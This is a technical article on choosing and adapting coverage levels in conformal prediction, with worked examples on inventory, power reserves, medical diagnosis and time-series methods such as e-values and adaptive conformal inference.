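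A planning team can also choose alpha from the number of misses it has time to investigate. If it can investigate 10 products a week out of 500, alpha should be 10/500, or 2%. That means a 98% interval, which needs at least 49 calibration cases. Ten misses a week is only an average, though, and misses often occur together. An unexpected heatwave could push demand for 200 products outside their intervals in the same week.

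### Five questions to ask in order

Users who can't put an exact price on a miss can still narrow down the level by answering these questions:

1. What will someone do when the outcome falls outside the interval? If nobody will act on it, a customary level is good enough. If a miss does cost something, the user should work out whether the cost grows with the size of the miss.
2. Which side hurts? If only one does, a one-sided limit puts all of alpha there.
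3. How many misses can people handle in a week or a year?
4. Do the data support the level? The calibration set must have at least 1/alpha − 1 cases, and preferably enough to leave several errors above the threshold.
5. Is the interval still narrow enough to act on? Wang and Girolimetto note that a 90% interval for electricity prices helps traders and planners only if it is narrow enough to distinguish different levels of price risk.

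If the answer to the last question is no, the user needs a better forecaster or has to accept a lower coverage level and prepare for more outcomes to fall outside the interval.

The answers can lead to very different levels. Suppose a grid operator is deciding how much reserve capacity to keep ready, with invented but plausible costs. Each megawatt of reserve costs $10 an hour, whether or not it is needed, and each megawatt of unmet demand costs customers $10,000 an hour. Only shortfalls matter, so the operator needs only an upper limit on demand. As with the upper half of the gas contract, the chance that demand exceeds the limit should be 10/10,000, which gives a one-sided level of 99.9%. Demand would exceed the limit in about nine hours a year.

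The data barely support this level. Six weeks of records meet the minimum of 999 hours, but summer data are of little use for estimating winter errors, and errors in neighbouring hours are closely related. Even three years of hourly records contain only about 26 errors above the threshold, and these may all come from a few storms. If the operator can buy emergency power from a neighbouring grid for $500 per megawatt-hour, its own reserve only needs to reach the 98% quantile, and three years of records contain about 526 errors above that threshold. The operator would then have to check separately that the neighbouring grid could supply enough power in a crisis.

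A call centre scheduling its staff is at the other extreme. Suppose an agent costs $150 a shift when booked in advance and $350 at short notice, and a surplus agent does paperwork worth $50. Booking one agent too few wastes $200 and booking one too many wastes $100, so the manager should schedule for the 67% quantile of demand (200/300). Demand will exceed the schedule on one working day in three, or about 83 days a year. That would be intolerable for a power grid, but the call centre only has to phone for extra agents and pay $200 more for each. A year of past working days is plenty of data for this level.

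### The case against a single interval

An interval gives two points of a distribution, but the decision may depend on a different one. Suppose two products both have a 90% interval from 150 to 250 units. Demand for the first is usually close to 200, while demand for the second is usually close to either 155 or 245, equally often. At $6 per unit short and $2 per unit left over, the manager should order slightly more than 200 units of the first product and about 245 of the second, even though their intervals are identical.

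Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a user who wants the best average result has no single correct way to choose an action from a set of labels. A doctor who receives a set containing melanoma and psoriasis can't tell from it which condition is more likely. With calibrated probabilities, by contrast, a user with no other information can choose the action with the best expected result. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, conditions given a 20% probability are present 20% of the time.

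The coverage level can also mislead people about a particular set, because the chance that the set contains the true state may be much higher or lower than that level. In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, three states have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before anyone sees the forecast, and a set with a 95% coverage level contains only the second and third. A reader who assumes that this set has a 95% chance of containing the true state might divide the 95% in proportion to the earlier probabilities, giving 63% to the second state and 32% to the third, with 5% left for the first.

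The objection is weaker when the person building the interval knows what decision it will be used for. The factory buying gas needs exactly two quantiles, and an interval with the right probability in each tail provides both. The objection is stronger when a forecaster publishes one interval for many users with different costs.

Calibrating probabilities for many labels takes a lot of data, though, and a set can save time by directing an expert's attention to a few possibilities. The choice may also make little difference to accuracy. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment comparing conformal sets with plain lists of the most probable labels. Even on the images where conformal sets had their biggest advantage, they improved people's accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

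#### Full predictive distributions

The most direct remedy is to give users the whole distribution. The warehouse manager can add each of the 19 signed errors to next week's forecast to get 19 equally likely values for demand, then calculate the average cost of any order over those values. In 2018, Vovk and Claus Bendtsen proposed a way to make decisions from such conformal distributions.

This removes the need to choose alpha in advance, because the costs determine which part of the distribution matters. But the probabilities are still averages over all kinds of weeks, and 19 errors give no information about how far a future error might exceed the largest of them.

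#### Conformal risk control

Another option is to limit the expected loss instead of the share of misses. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three co-authors introduced this method, conformal risk control, in 2022. The user chooses a loss that never increases as the interval widens, and a target for its average. If B is the largest possible loss, the method uses the narrowest interval for which

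(total loss on the n calibration cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ target.

Adding B amounts to assuming the new case will have the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the formula is the same as the split conformal rule that counts the new case as a miss in advance.

Suppose the warehouse can never be more than 100 units short, and the manager wants the shortage to average no more than 8 units a week. With 19 calibration weeks, the total shortage in those weeks can be at most 20 × 8 − 100 = 60 units. Ordering 31 units more than the forecast would have left the warehouse 7, 16 and 39 units short in the three worst weeks, a total of 62. Ordering 32 units more than the forecast would have reduced the total to 59, so the manager should order 232 units.

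No finite order can guarantee an average shortage below 5 units with this calibration set, because the added term alone contributes 100/20 = 5. MAPIE's *Choosing the Right Algorithm*, a guide to the Python library, warns that such targets can be infeasible and that users may need more data or a better model. It recommends risk control when users need a guarantee on a decision metric, such as the share of true cases a classifier finds, rather than on coverage. Some of the library's methods keep the loss below the target with a chosen confidence, but they require independent cases.

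The user still has to choose the target, but a manager and a sales team can probably discuss a target of "8 units short a week" more easily than a miscoverage level.

#### Users who want to avoid bad outcomes

Some users want the best result they can count on with probability 1 − alpha, rather than the best average result. This is the idea behind value at risk, applied to benefits instead of losses. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that prediction sets contain all the information such users need. These users should find each action's worst result over the outcomes in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is best. If they know only that the set has its stated coverage, no other rule gives a better guarantee.

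With the warehouse's 90% interval, an order of 224 units loses 6 × 23 = $138 at the top of the interval and 2 × 71 = $142 at the bottom. The manager can therefore expect to lose no more than $142 in at least 90% of weeks. Any other whole number of units has a higher worst-case loss within the interval.

Kiyani and colleagues tested their approach on chest X-rays, using this table of benefits for each action.

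| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being normal and a 20% chance of having pneumonia. Taking no action has the highest expected benefit, 8, compared with 4.6 for more tests. If the prediction set contains both conditions, though, the cautious rule chooses more tests, because their benefit is at least 4, while taking no action could have a benefit of 0.

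Choosing the action with the highest expected benefit, based on calibrated probabilities, gave the best average benefit in the experiment, but it meant taking no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. With alpha at 0.02, the cautious method reduced this to less than 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%. In a second test, on film recommendations with alpha at 0.05, the cautious method made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and lowered the average benefit by 15%.

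The X-ray result depends heavily on the benefits in the table. If leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated is a critical mistake, a benefit of 0 may be too high. A large negative number would make the expected-benefit rule more cautious too. The case for prediction sets is therefore strongest when users can't reliably estimate how bad a disaster would be but can say how often they would tolerate one.

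Unlike ordinary conformal sets, the method's sets also depend on the benefits of each action, and a label in the 90% set may drop out of the 95% set. The guarantee is an average over all decisions, so it could fail for a particular group, such as patients who are sent home. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses guarantees for each action separately. These methods still take alpha as an input.

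### Tuning the level to the people who use it

When a person picks the final answer from a set of labels, a large set makes the choice harder, but a small one is more likely to leave out the right answer. Researchers can look for the alpha at which people choose most accurately, instead of estimating how much each problem matters.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, designed a system that requires experts to choose from the set. They tested it on 10,000 photographs in 10 categories, each with about 50 existing human answers. The average person was right 94.7% of the time, and three image classifiers were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. With the best alpha the search found, accuracy rose to between 98.7% and 99.0%, compared with 96.7% to 98.0% for sets of a fixed size.

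The researchers simulated people's choices in this test instead of having anyone use the system. Their statistical model, fitted to the existing answers, assumes that removing some options does not change a person's relative preference between the others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that such work takes for granted that people can use prediction sets well, and reports evidence that they can.

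In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ran the experiment with 2,751 people recruited online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories. The participants saw every set that the classifier could produce at any alpha. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8%.

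One version of the system made participants choose from the set, and the other also let them answer "Other" and pick a label outside it. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive alpha. With the freer version, they found the right label outside the set less often than they missed it when it was in the set.

Testing every alpha separately would take many answers, because 120 calibration photographs allow 120 different levels. The researchers needed fewer because they assumed that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set containing that label. Each answer therefore provides information about many levels. The alpha they found gave higher accuracy than the one from the earlier simulation method, so testing real users was worthwhile. However, the participants were not specialists, and all the photographs came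 from one collection.

The most accurate level may still be unacceptable, because a person who would have been right alone can be wrong with the system if the set leaves out the correct label. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses conformal risk control to limit how often this happens. On the same kind of photographs, every system that narrowed people's choices caused some of this harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a limit of 1% of cases. The paper's measure counts all mistakes as equally harmful, so a hospital would also have to weigh a missed cancer against a missed rash.

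Hullman and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level from a single experiment of this kind. The 2022 simulations support this warning, because the best alpha was lower for more accurate experts. A level tuned on beginners would therefore give specialists sets that were too small.

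## Changing the level after seeing the intervals

Many users choose a coverage level, find the intervals too wide to act on, and then want to lower the level. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a doctor whose 99% prediction set contains seven possible diagnoses, while the 98% set contains only three. Raising alpha from 1% to 2% seems a small increase in risk for a much more useful answer, and most doctors would accept it. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who considers switching from 95% to 80% because most of the 95% sets contain both possible labels.

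The usual coverage guarantee doesn't apply to such choices, because it holds only for an alpha that does not depend on the data. (Adaptive conformal inference, which the next section covers, also changes alpha as outcomes arrive, but it follows a fixed rule to reach an unchanged target.)

### Why the guarantee fails

Suppose the warehouse manager needs an interval that extends at most 50 units on either side of the forecast, and that 90% of all forecast errors are within 50 units. The manager has 19 calibration weeks and reports the highest coverage level whose interval is narrow enough.

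A 95% interval extends as far as the largest of the 19 errors, so the manager reports 95% whenever all 19 are within 50 units. If the weeks are independent, this happens in 0.9^19 = 13.5% of calibration sets. In those cases, the interval covers at most 90% of outcomes, and its average coverage is 0.9 × 19/20 = 85.5%. It therefore misses 14.5% of outcomes on average, almost three times the stated 5%.

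Averaged over all calibration sets, 95% intervals cover at least 95% of outcomes. But the manager uses them only when the calibration errors happen to be small, which is when the intervals are most likely to be too narrow. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as a selective inference problem, where a guarantee that holds on average may fail for the cases that a data-dependent rule selects. Gauthier and colleagues compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report one that gives a statistically significant result.

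The doctor chooses alpha based on the patient instead of the calibration set. If the doctor never raises alpha above 2%, every set includes all the diagnoses in the 98% set, so the overall miss rate is at most 2%. But that rate is an average over all patients, and the miss rate may be much higher among those with seven plausible diagnoses, who are probably harder to diagnose than most.

A user who wants to be able to lower the level later can therefore choose the lowest acceptable level in advance and claim only that level. The doctor could truthfully claim 98% coverage over all patients, but could not claim 99% for the patients with the larger sets or 98% for those with the smaller ones.

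### Choosing the level on separate data

The simplest remedy is to choose alpha on data not used in the final calibration. The previous section's rule for weighing width against misses used the same 19 errors that set the threshold. It tends to put the threshold just below a large gap in the sorted errors, and errors from another 19 weeks would have gaps in different places. The manager could instead apply the rule to the previous year's errors, then calibrate once on the 19 weeks at the chosen level.

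Sarkar and Kuchibhotla outline a version that splits the data into three parts: a fitting set, a calibration set and a "precision set", on which the user measures the average size of the prediction sets at each level. In their description, the thresholds for these trial prediction sets come from the calibration set. With absolute errors, all the intervals at a given level have the same width, so the precision set would add no information and the choice of alpha would still depend on the calibration errors. It is safer to calculate the trial thresholds from the precision set instead.

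Splitting the data again leaves fewer cases for fitting and calibration. The chosen level also produces the desired set size only approximately. Even if sets at that level average one label on the precision set, a new case may still get two.

### Publishing several levels

A forecaster can also publish intervals at several levels fixed in advance, such as 80%, 90% and 95%. Each is valid on its own. A reader who always uses the 95% interval because shortages are expensive keeps the 95% guarantee, since that reason doesn't depend on the calibration errors. But someone who looks at all three intervals and picks the widest that still seems usable is in the same position as the manager with the 50-unit limit, and can rely only on the lowest level, 80%, as an average over all the choices.

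### Bounds that hold at every level

Sarkar and Kuchibhotla mainly propose making the guarantee hold for all levels simultaneously, so that it still holds whichever level the user chooses. They use the calibration set to estimate the coverage at every threshold and put a confidence band around the estimates. With probability 1 − delta, the true coverage lies inside the band at every threshold.

The easiest band to calculate comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which has the same width at every threshold. To claim a level of 1 − alpha, the user needs a threshold that at least this share of the calibration scores do not exceed:

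1 − alpha + sqrt(ln(2/delta)/(2n)).

With 1,000 calibration cases and a delta of 0.1, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a 90% interval uses the 939th smallest score. For a single level fixed in advance, the 913th smallest score gives the same assurance.

Small calibration sets can't support high coverage levels this way. With 19 errors and a delta of 0.1, the margin is 28 points, so you can claim only 72% coverage even for the interval that reaches the largest error. At the same delta, a finite 90% interval needs at least 150 calibration cases, a 95% interval needs 600 and a 99% interval needs 14,979.

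A band by Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner is narrower than the DKW band where coverage is close to 0% or 100% and easier to estimate precisely, but its limits have to be computed by simulation. In a test that used 300 calibration cases of noise from aircraft wing sections, it gave narrower intervals than the DKW band at coverage levels of 75% and above, while the DKW band did better at lower levels.

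Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also tested both bands on photographs of clothing in 10 categories, with 10,000 calibration images. At stated levels of 87% or less, every method returned a single label per image and covered 88.08% of outcomes, the same as the classifier's accuracy on the test images. Lowering the level further would therefore have reduced the stated coverage without making the sets smaller.

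These bounds require independent cases from one distribution. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla leave open whether they extend to exchangeable data.

### E-values

E-values allow users to choose alpha after seeing the data without assuming independence, but they usually make the intervals wider. An e-value is a number from a random quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most 1. Markov's inequality limits how often such a quantity can be large. If it were 20 or more in over 5% of cases, those cases alone would push its average above 1. In general,

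P(e ≥ 1/alpha) ≤ alpha.

To build a prediction set, the user needs an e-value that is large when an outcome fits the forecast badly. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, use the new case's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores, including its own:

e = new score / average of all n + 1 scores.

This is the soft-rank e-value. If the cases are exchangeable, every score has the same expected share of the total, so the average of e is exactly 1. The prediction set contains every outcome for which e is less than 1/alpha. The soft-rank method uses the size of the new score, whereas ordinary conformal prediction uses only its rank.

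#### The guarantee

Suppose the user chooses alpha in any way at all. If the outcome falls outside the set, its e-value is at least 1/alpha. If it falls inside, its e-value is at least zero. A quantity equal to 1/alpha after a miss and zero after a hit is therefore never larger than e, so its average is at most 1. This gives

average of [P(miss, given the chosen alpha) / alpha] ≤ 1.

This is the usual coverage inequality when alpha is fixed, but when alpha changes, it allows the miss rate to exceed the stated rate at some levels as long as it is low enough at others.

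The ordinary method has no such limit. Someone who chose alpha in the worst possible way could raise the average ratio to 3.6 with 19 calibration cases and to 7.5 with 999. They would have to know the outcome in advance, so real users will raise the ratio less, but the e-value guarantee holds even for someone who knows the outcome.

The guarantee concerns the ratio of the miss rate to alpha, which is harder to interpret than a miss rate. Suppose a user sets alpha to 5% half the time and 20% the other half. The guarantee still holds if the intervals never miss at 5% and miss 40% of the time at 20%, because the ratios, 0 and 2, average 1. The overall miss rate is then 20%, although the average alpha is only 12.5%. If the chosen alphas are all close together, the overall miss rate is at most about the average alpha. Gauthier and colleagues derive this simpler statement with a first-order approximation.

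#### The price in width

With absolute errors as scores, the soft-rank interval has a simple formula. Its half-width is

sum of the n calibration errors / ((n + 1) × alpha − 1).

The warehouse's 19 errors add up to 341, so the half-width is 341/(20 × alpha − 1). The last column of the table uses squared errors as scores, with the results converted back into units of demand.

| Coverage level | Half-width, ordinary method | Half-width, e-values with absolute errors | Half-width, e-values with squared errors |
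|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 38 | 36 |
| 80% | 31 | 114 | 63 |
| 90% | 47 | 341 | 109 |
| 95% | 70 | infinite | infinite |

At 90%, the e-value interval with absolute errors runs from below zero to 541 units, which is too wide to be useful for ordering stock. More calibration data would narrow it, but if the errors still averaged 17.9 units, the half-width would approach 17.9/alpha, or about 180 units at 90%.

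Gauthier and colleagues write that e-value methods generally give "slightly larger prediction sets" than the ordinary method at a fixed alpha. This can be far from true for intervals, as the warehouse figures show. It is more accurate for labels, because raising the score threshold often adds no labels to the set. Suppose a classifier's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true label, and 99 calibration photographs have an average score of 0.2. At 90% coverage, the e-value set includes every label with a probability above about 11%. If the classifier gives "blackbird" a probability of 97%, the set contains only that label, as it would with a much stricter threshold.

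The score also affects how much wider e-value intervals are than ordinary ones. Squaring the errors leaves ordinary intervals unchanged, because the errors keep the same ranks, but it reduces the 90% e-value half-width from 341 to 109. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) point out in *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation* that Markov's inequality is tightest when a quantity takes only two values. Suppose the manager had decided in advance to score every error above 47 as 1 and every other error as 0. Only one of the 19 errors is above 47, so a new error above 47 would have an e-value of 1/(2/20) = 10. The 90% interval would then have a half-width of 47, the same as the ordinary one. But lowering the level to 50% would not narrow the interval, and raising it to 95% would make the interval infinite. Choosing a score that makes the interval narrow at one level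 therefore removes most of the freedom to choose another level.

Gauthier and colleagues consider it "somewhat unfair" to compare the two methods at a fixed alpha, because e-values provide a stronger guarantee. That comparison is still the right one for a manager who can choose 90% coverage beforehand and doesn't need the extra guarantee.

### Backward conformal prediction

Some users know how large a set they can handle but not what coverage it will have. A doctor, for example, may have time to investigate only three diagnoses, whatever the patient's symptoms. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) lets the user fix the maximum size, then finds the smallest alpha at which the e-value set fits within that limit.

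In another example with the same 99 calibration photographs, the classifier estimates a 62% probability that a photograph shows a blackbird, 30% a starling and 8% a crow. A set of at most two labels has to leave out the crow, which requires an alpha of about 9%. Leaving out the starling too, so that only one label remains, raises alpha to about 17%. The user can then decide whether the smaller set justifies the higher alpha.

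Alpha now varies from case to case, and the method's stated coverage is 1 minus the average alpha. To estimate that average, the user treats each calibration case in turn as new, finds the alpha it would need, and averages the results. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and bounded scores, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n) when the size limit is constant. If the limit varies with the case, the result also requires a stability condition.

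One test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 categories, and a classifier that was right 91.1% of the time. It included calibration sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 images and limits of one to three labels, with 200 runs for each combination. Coverage was always higher than 1 minus the average alpha, and larger calibration sets gave better estimates of that average.

A second experiment used records of breast tumours labelled benign or malignant. With ordinary conformal prediction at an alpha of 0.02, 166 of 200 test cases got a single label, 33 got both labels and one got an empty set. Backward conformal prediction limited every set to one label. Most of the difference came from the change in alpha, since the ordinary method gave 196 single-label sets out of 200 when the researchers ran it at the backward method's average alpha.

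The reported coverage can be much too pessimistic. In a test by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 200 calibration images and a limit of two labels, the true miss rate was 2.26%, but the estimates differed from it by an average of 5.38 percentage points. A hospital that automated only cases above a safety threshold would send many safe ones to a doctor for review. Liu and colleagues then replaced each score with zero if it was below the cut-off implied by the size limit, and with a constant if it was above. This reduced the gap to 0.72 points without changing the sets. Over five size rules, the average gap fell from 4.21 to 1.12 points.

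A simple count may be good enough for a user who only needs the overall miss rate. A set limited to two labels always contains the classifier's two most probable labels, so the user can count how many calibration images have a true label outside those two. With 200 independent images and a true miss rate of 2.26%, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The backward method is more useful when the user wants a separate alpha for each case.

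*Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to radio networks. A base station may choose a beam that covers every location in a prediction set for a phone's position. A larger set needs a wider beam, which carries less data, but a phone outside the set has an outage. If the network limits the size of every set, the researchers use the backward method, with its guarantee on the average ratio. If it limits only the average size, they choose one threshold for all cases and give an estimate of the miss rate that holds with a chosen confidence. In three applications, their estimates were about as accurate as those taken directly from the model's own probabilities, which have no such guarantee.

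### Adaptive coverage policies

A strict size limit treats easy and hard cases alike. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's 2026 paper instead trains a small neural network to choose alpha for each case. The network receives the sum of the calibration scores and the new case's score for every possible label. It learns to minimise

average set size + lambda × average alpha,

where lambda is a penalty that the user sets. A larger lambda leads to larger sets and higher coverage. The training examples come from the calibration set itself, with each case in turn playing the part of the new one. This reuse would break the ordinary guarantee, but the e-value guarantee allows alpha to depend on the calibration data.

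The user can also specify an average set size and use a search to find the penalty. In one CIFAR-10 test with a target of two labels, the search found a penalty (lambda) of 65, and the sets for 100 new images averaged 2.07 labels.

In another test, the researchers trained the network with a lambda of 50 on five different calibration sets of 100 images each. The table compares the network's prediction sets with those from two methods that used a fixed alpha equal to the network's average alpha.

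| Method | Average number of labels | Allows alpha to depend on the data |
|---|---|---|
| E-values, alpha chosen for each image | 1.63 | yes |
| E-values, fixed alpha | 1.92 | yes |
| Ordinary conformal prediction, fixed alpha | 1.18 | no |

Adapting alpha to each image made the e-value sets 15% smaller, but they were still 38% larger than the ordinary sets. The ordinary method had an advantage, however, because its alpha came from the network, and a user without the network would have had to find a suitable level some other way.

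The approach is not ready for most numerical forecasts. With absolute errors, the soft-rank interval has the same width for every new case, so the network has nothing to adapt to. In a simulation where the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the average interval width was 9.31, almost three times that of an ideal 90% interval. Gauthier and colleagues call such intervals too large and rigid for practical use and suggest scores that adjust to the difficulty of each case. They also note that it may be preferable for users with a history of earlier predictions to work out a good level from it and then apply the ordinary method. A warehouse with several years of forecasts has such a history.

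## Keeping coverage on target as conditions change

Past forecast errors are useful for calibration only if they resemble future ones. Over months or years they often don't, and intervals built from them then miss the outcome too often or become needlessly wide. Several methods address this by adjusting the intervals after every outcome.

### How time series break exchangeability

Exchangeable cases could just as well have come in any other order. Forecasts made over time violate this condition in four main ways.

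- **Dependence.** Neighbouring outcomes resemble each other. Stocker and colleagues give the example of daily temperature, where one hot day usually follows another. A forecaster calibrated in a mild spell has a record of small errors, and a heatwave then brings several large ones in a row.
- **Drift.** Conditions change gradually. On the night of a US election, large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones, and western counties later than eastern ones. The counties already counted therefore become a poorer and poorer guide to the rest. Gibbs and Candès used the 2020 presidential election as a test case for this reason.
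- **Sudden breaks.** Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, calibrated a 90% interval on errors from before the change and found that it covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days.
- **Clustered volatility.** Calm days on the stock market tend to follow calm days, and turbulent days follow turbulent ones. Even if the forecasts stay right on average, an interval calibrated in a calm period is too narrow for a turbulent one.

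### Dependence matters less than change

Dependence alone does little damage if the process is stable, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady prove a bound for ordinary split conformal prediction with n calibration errors. If the forecaster is fixed in advance and doesn't use recent outcomes, then for any gap of tau periods,

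coverage ≥ 1 − alpha − [tau/(n + 1) + 2 × beta(tau)].

Here beta(tau) measures how strongly two stretches of the series depend on each other when tau periods separate them, and is zero if they are independent. Suppose the warehouse's forecast errors are independent once they are more than four weeks apart. With 199 calibration weeks, the loss is at most 4/200, so a 90% interval covers at least 88% of outcomes. With 19 weeks, the loss could be as much as 20 percentage points.

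*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) gave an earlier bound that shrinks only with the square root of tau/n, or about 14 points for 199 weeks, ignoring constants. Barber and Pananjady also show that their bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because some stable processes lose that much coverage.

The bound applies to coverage averaged over all the histories the process might have produced. In any one history, the misses can still cluster, as they would in a heatwave.

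A larger calibration set does not keep coverage on target when conditions change. If errors follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation doubles overnight, an interval that covered 90% of outcomes now covers 59%, whether it was calibrated on 100 earlier errors or 100,000.

No method can guarantee coverage of the next outcome without assuming something about how conditions may change. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that an unforeseen shift can push an outcome outside almost any interval issued beforehand. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) note in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* that only infinite intervals would be safe. Many methods for time series therefore aim for long-run coverage, which means keeping the share of misses close to alpha over many forecasts.

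### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, treats the level itself as something to adjust. The target alpha stays fixed, but each interval uses a working alpha, alpha(t), which changes after every outcome:

alpha(t+1) = alpha(t) + gamma × (alpha − err(t)).

The term err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and gamma is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a gamma of 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 0.1, a miss lowers the working alpha by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, which is the ratio a 90% interval should produce.

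With the warehouse's 19 past errors, a working alpha of 0.1 gives a half-width of 47 units. One miss lowers the working alpha to 0.0955, which raises the rank k from 18 to 19 and the half-width to 70. If the calibration errors stay the same, the half-width returns to 47 after nine hits. With hundreds of errors, a single step would change the width much less. In practice, users also add each new error to the calibration set and refit the forecaster from time to time.

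#### The long-run bound

The guarantee holds without any assumption about the data. Its proof relies on the rule that the interval is infinite when the working alpha is below 0 and empty when it is above 1.

1. If the working alpha falls below 0, the next interval is infinite and must contain the outcome. The hit raises the working alpha. If it rises above 1, the next interval is empty, and the miss lowers it. A single step is always smaller than gamma, so the working alpha never leaves the range from −gamma to 1 + gamma.
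2. Adding up the updates over T forecasts with M misses gives alpha(T+1) = alpha(1) + gamma × (T × alpha − M).
3. Rearranging gives M/T − alpha = (alpha(1) − alpha(T+1)) / (T × gamma).
4. Because of step 1, the difference between alpha(1) and alpha(T+1) is at most max(alpha(1), 1 − alpha(1)) + gamma.

The miss rate therefore differs from alpha by at most

(max(alpha(1), 1 − alpha(1)) + gamma) / (T × gamma).

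With a starting alpha of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.005, the bound is 0.18 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.018 after 10,000. The first figure is large for a target of 0.1 mainly because it also allows for intervals that cover too often. The working alpha starts only 0.1 above zero, so by the third step, the miss rate after 1,000 forecasts can exceed 10% by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/(1,000 × 0.005), or 2.1 percentage points.

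The third step also gives the exact miss rate at any time. If the working alpha has fallen from 0.1 to 0.04 after 1,000 forecasts, the intervals have missed 0.1 + 0.06/5 = 11.2% of outcomes.

After two years of weekly forecasts, the same calculation limits the excess to about 20 percentage points, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

#### Why high levels are harder to maintain

With a target miss rate of 0.01 and the same gamma, the bound after 1,000 forecasts is 0.2, about 20 times the target. The limit on excess misses is again much tighter, at 0.003, but ACI enforces it with infinite intervals.

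Each miss now lowers the working alpha by 0.00495. Three misses in a row take it from 0.01 to −0.00485, and the next interval is infinite. Each hit then raises alpha by 0.00005, so the following 97 intervals are also infinite. A 90% interval with the same gamma would need 23 consecutive misses to become infinite.

The interval becomes infinite sooner when the calibration set is small. Under the usual rank formula, a set of n errors gives an infinite interval whenever the working alpha is below 1/(n + 1). With 199 errors, that limit is 0.005. At the 99% level, one miss lowers the working alpha to 0.00505, just above the limit, and a second miss makes the interval infinite.

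Reducing gamma to 0.0005 would make infinite intervals rarer, but the bound after 1,000 forecasts would be 1.98, which is too large to rule out any coverage rate. Replacing each infinite interval with the widest finite one removes the guarantee, because outcomes can repeatedly fall outside that interval. A user who wants 99% coverage under changing conditions therefore needs a long series of outcomes and a plan for periods when the method returns no usable range.

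#### Why long-run coverage is a weak guarantee

A rule that returns the whole number line in nine weeks out of every ten and an empty interval in the other has exactly 90% long-run coverage on any data, but it is useless to the warehouse manager. The bound on ACI's miss rate doesn't rule out this kind of behaviour, because it doesn't limit the width of the intervals or the chance of a miss in any particular week.

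Less extreme failures are harder to notice. A yearly miss rate of 10% can combine 2% in the quiet half of the year with 18% in the busy half. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) discusses a related criticism by Bastani and co-authors, that adaptive conformal inference (ACI) may reach its target by alternating between intervals that are too wide and too narrow, without ever learning the right width.

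Li separates two needs that people can confuse when they look at this average. An auditor reviewing a finished quarter wants its miss rate to be close to 10%, while an electricity dispatcher bidding on the next delivery period wants a 90% chance that the next interval will contain the actual value. ACI's guarantee suits the auditor but doesn't help the dispatcher without further assumptions about the data.

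#### Choosing the step size

A larger gamma corrects the miss rate faster but makes the intervals less steady. The table shows both effects for a target alpha of 0.1. The last column assumes stable conditions, independent errors and a calibration set large enough to give the right threshold for any level. Under these assumptions, the chance of a miss equals the working alpha, which has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of about gamma × alpha(1 − alpha)/2.

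| Step size (gamma) | Consecutive misses that make the interval infinite | Largest possible excess of misses over 1,000 forecasts | Typical variation in the chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 112 | 10.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.005 | 23 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 points | 4.7 points |

For comparison, the coverage of an ordinary 90% interval with 1,000 independent calibration cases has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. If conditions are stable, the adjustments therefore mostly add noise. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* contains a formula for the resulting increase in average width. For normal errors at the 90% level, the formula gives an increase of about 0.3% with a gamma of 0.005 and 1.6% with a gamma of 0.03.

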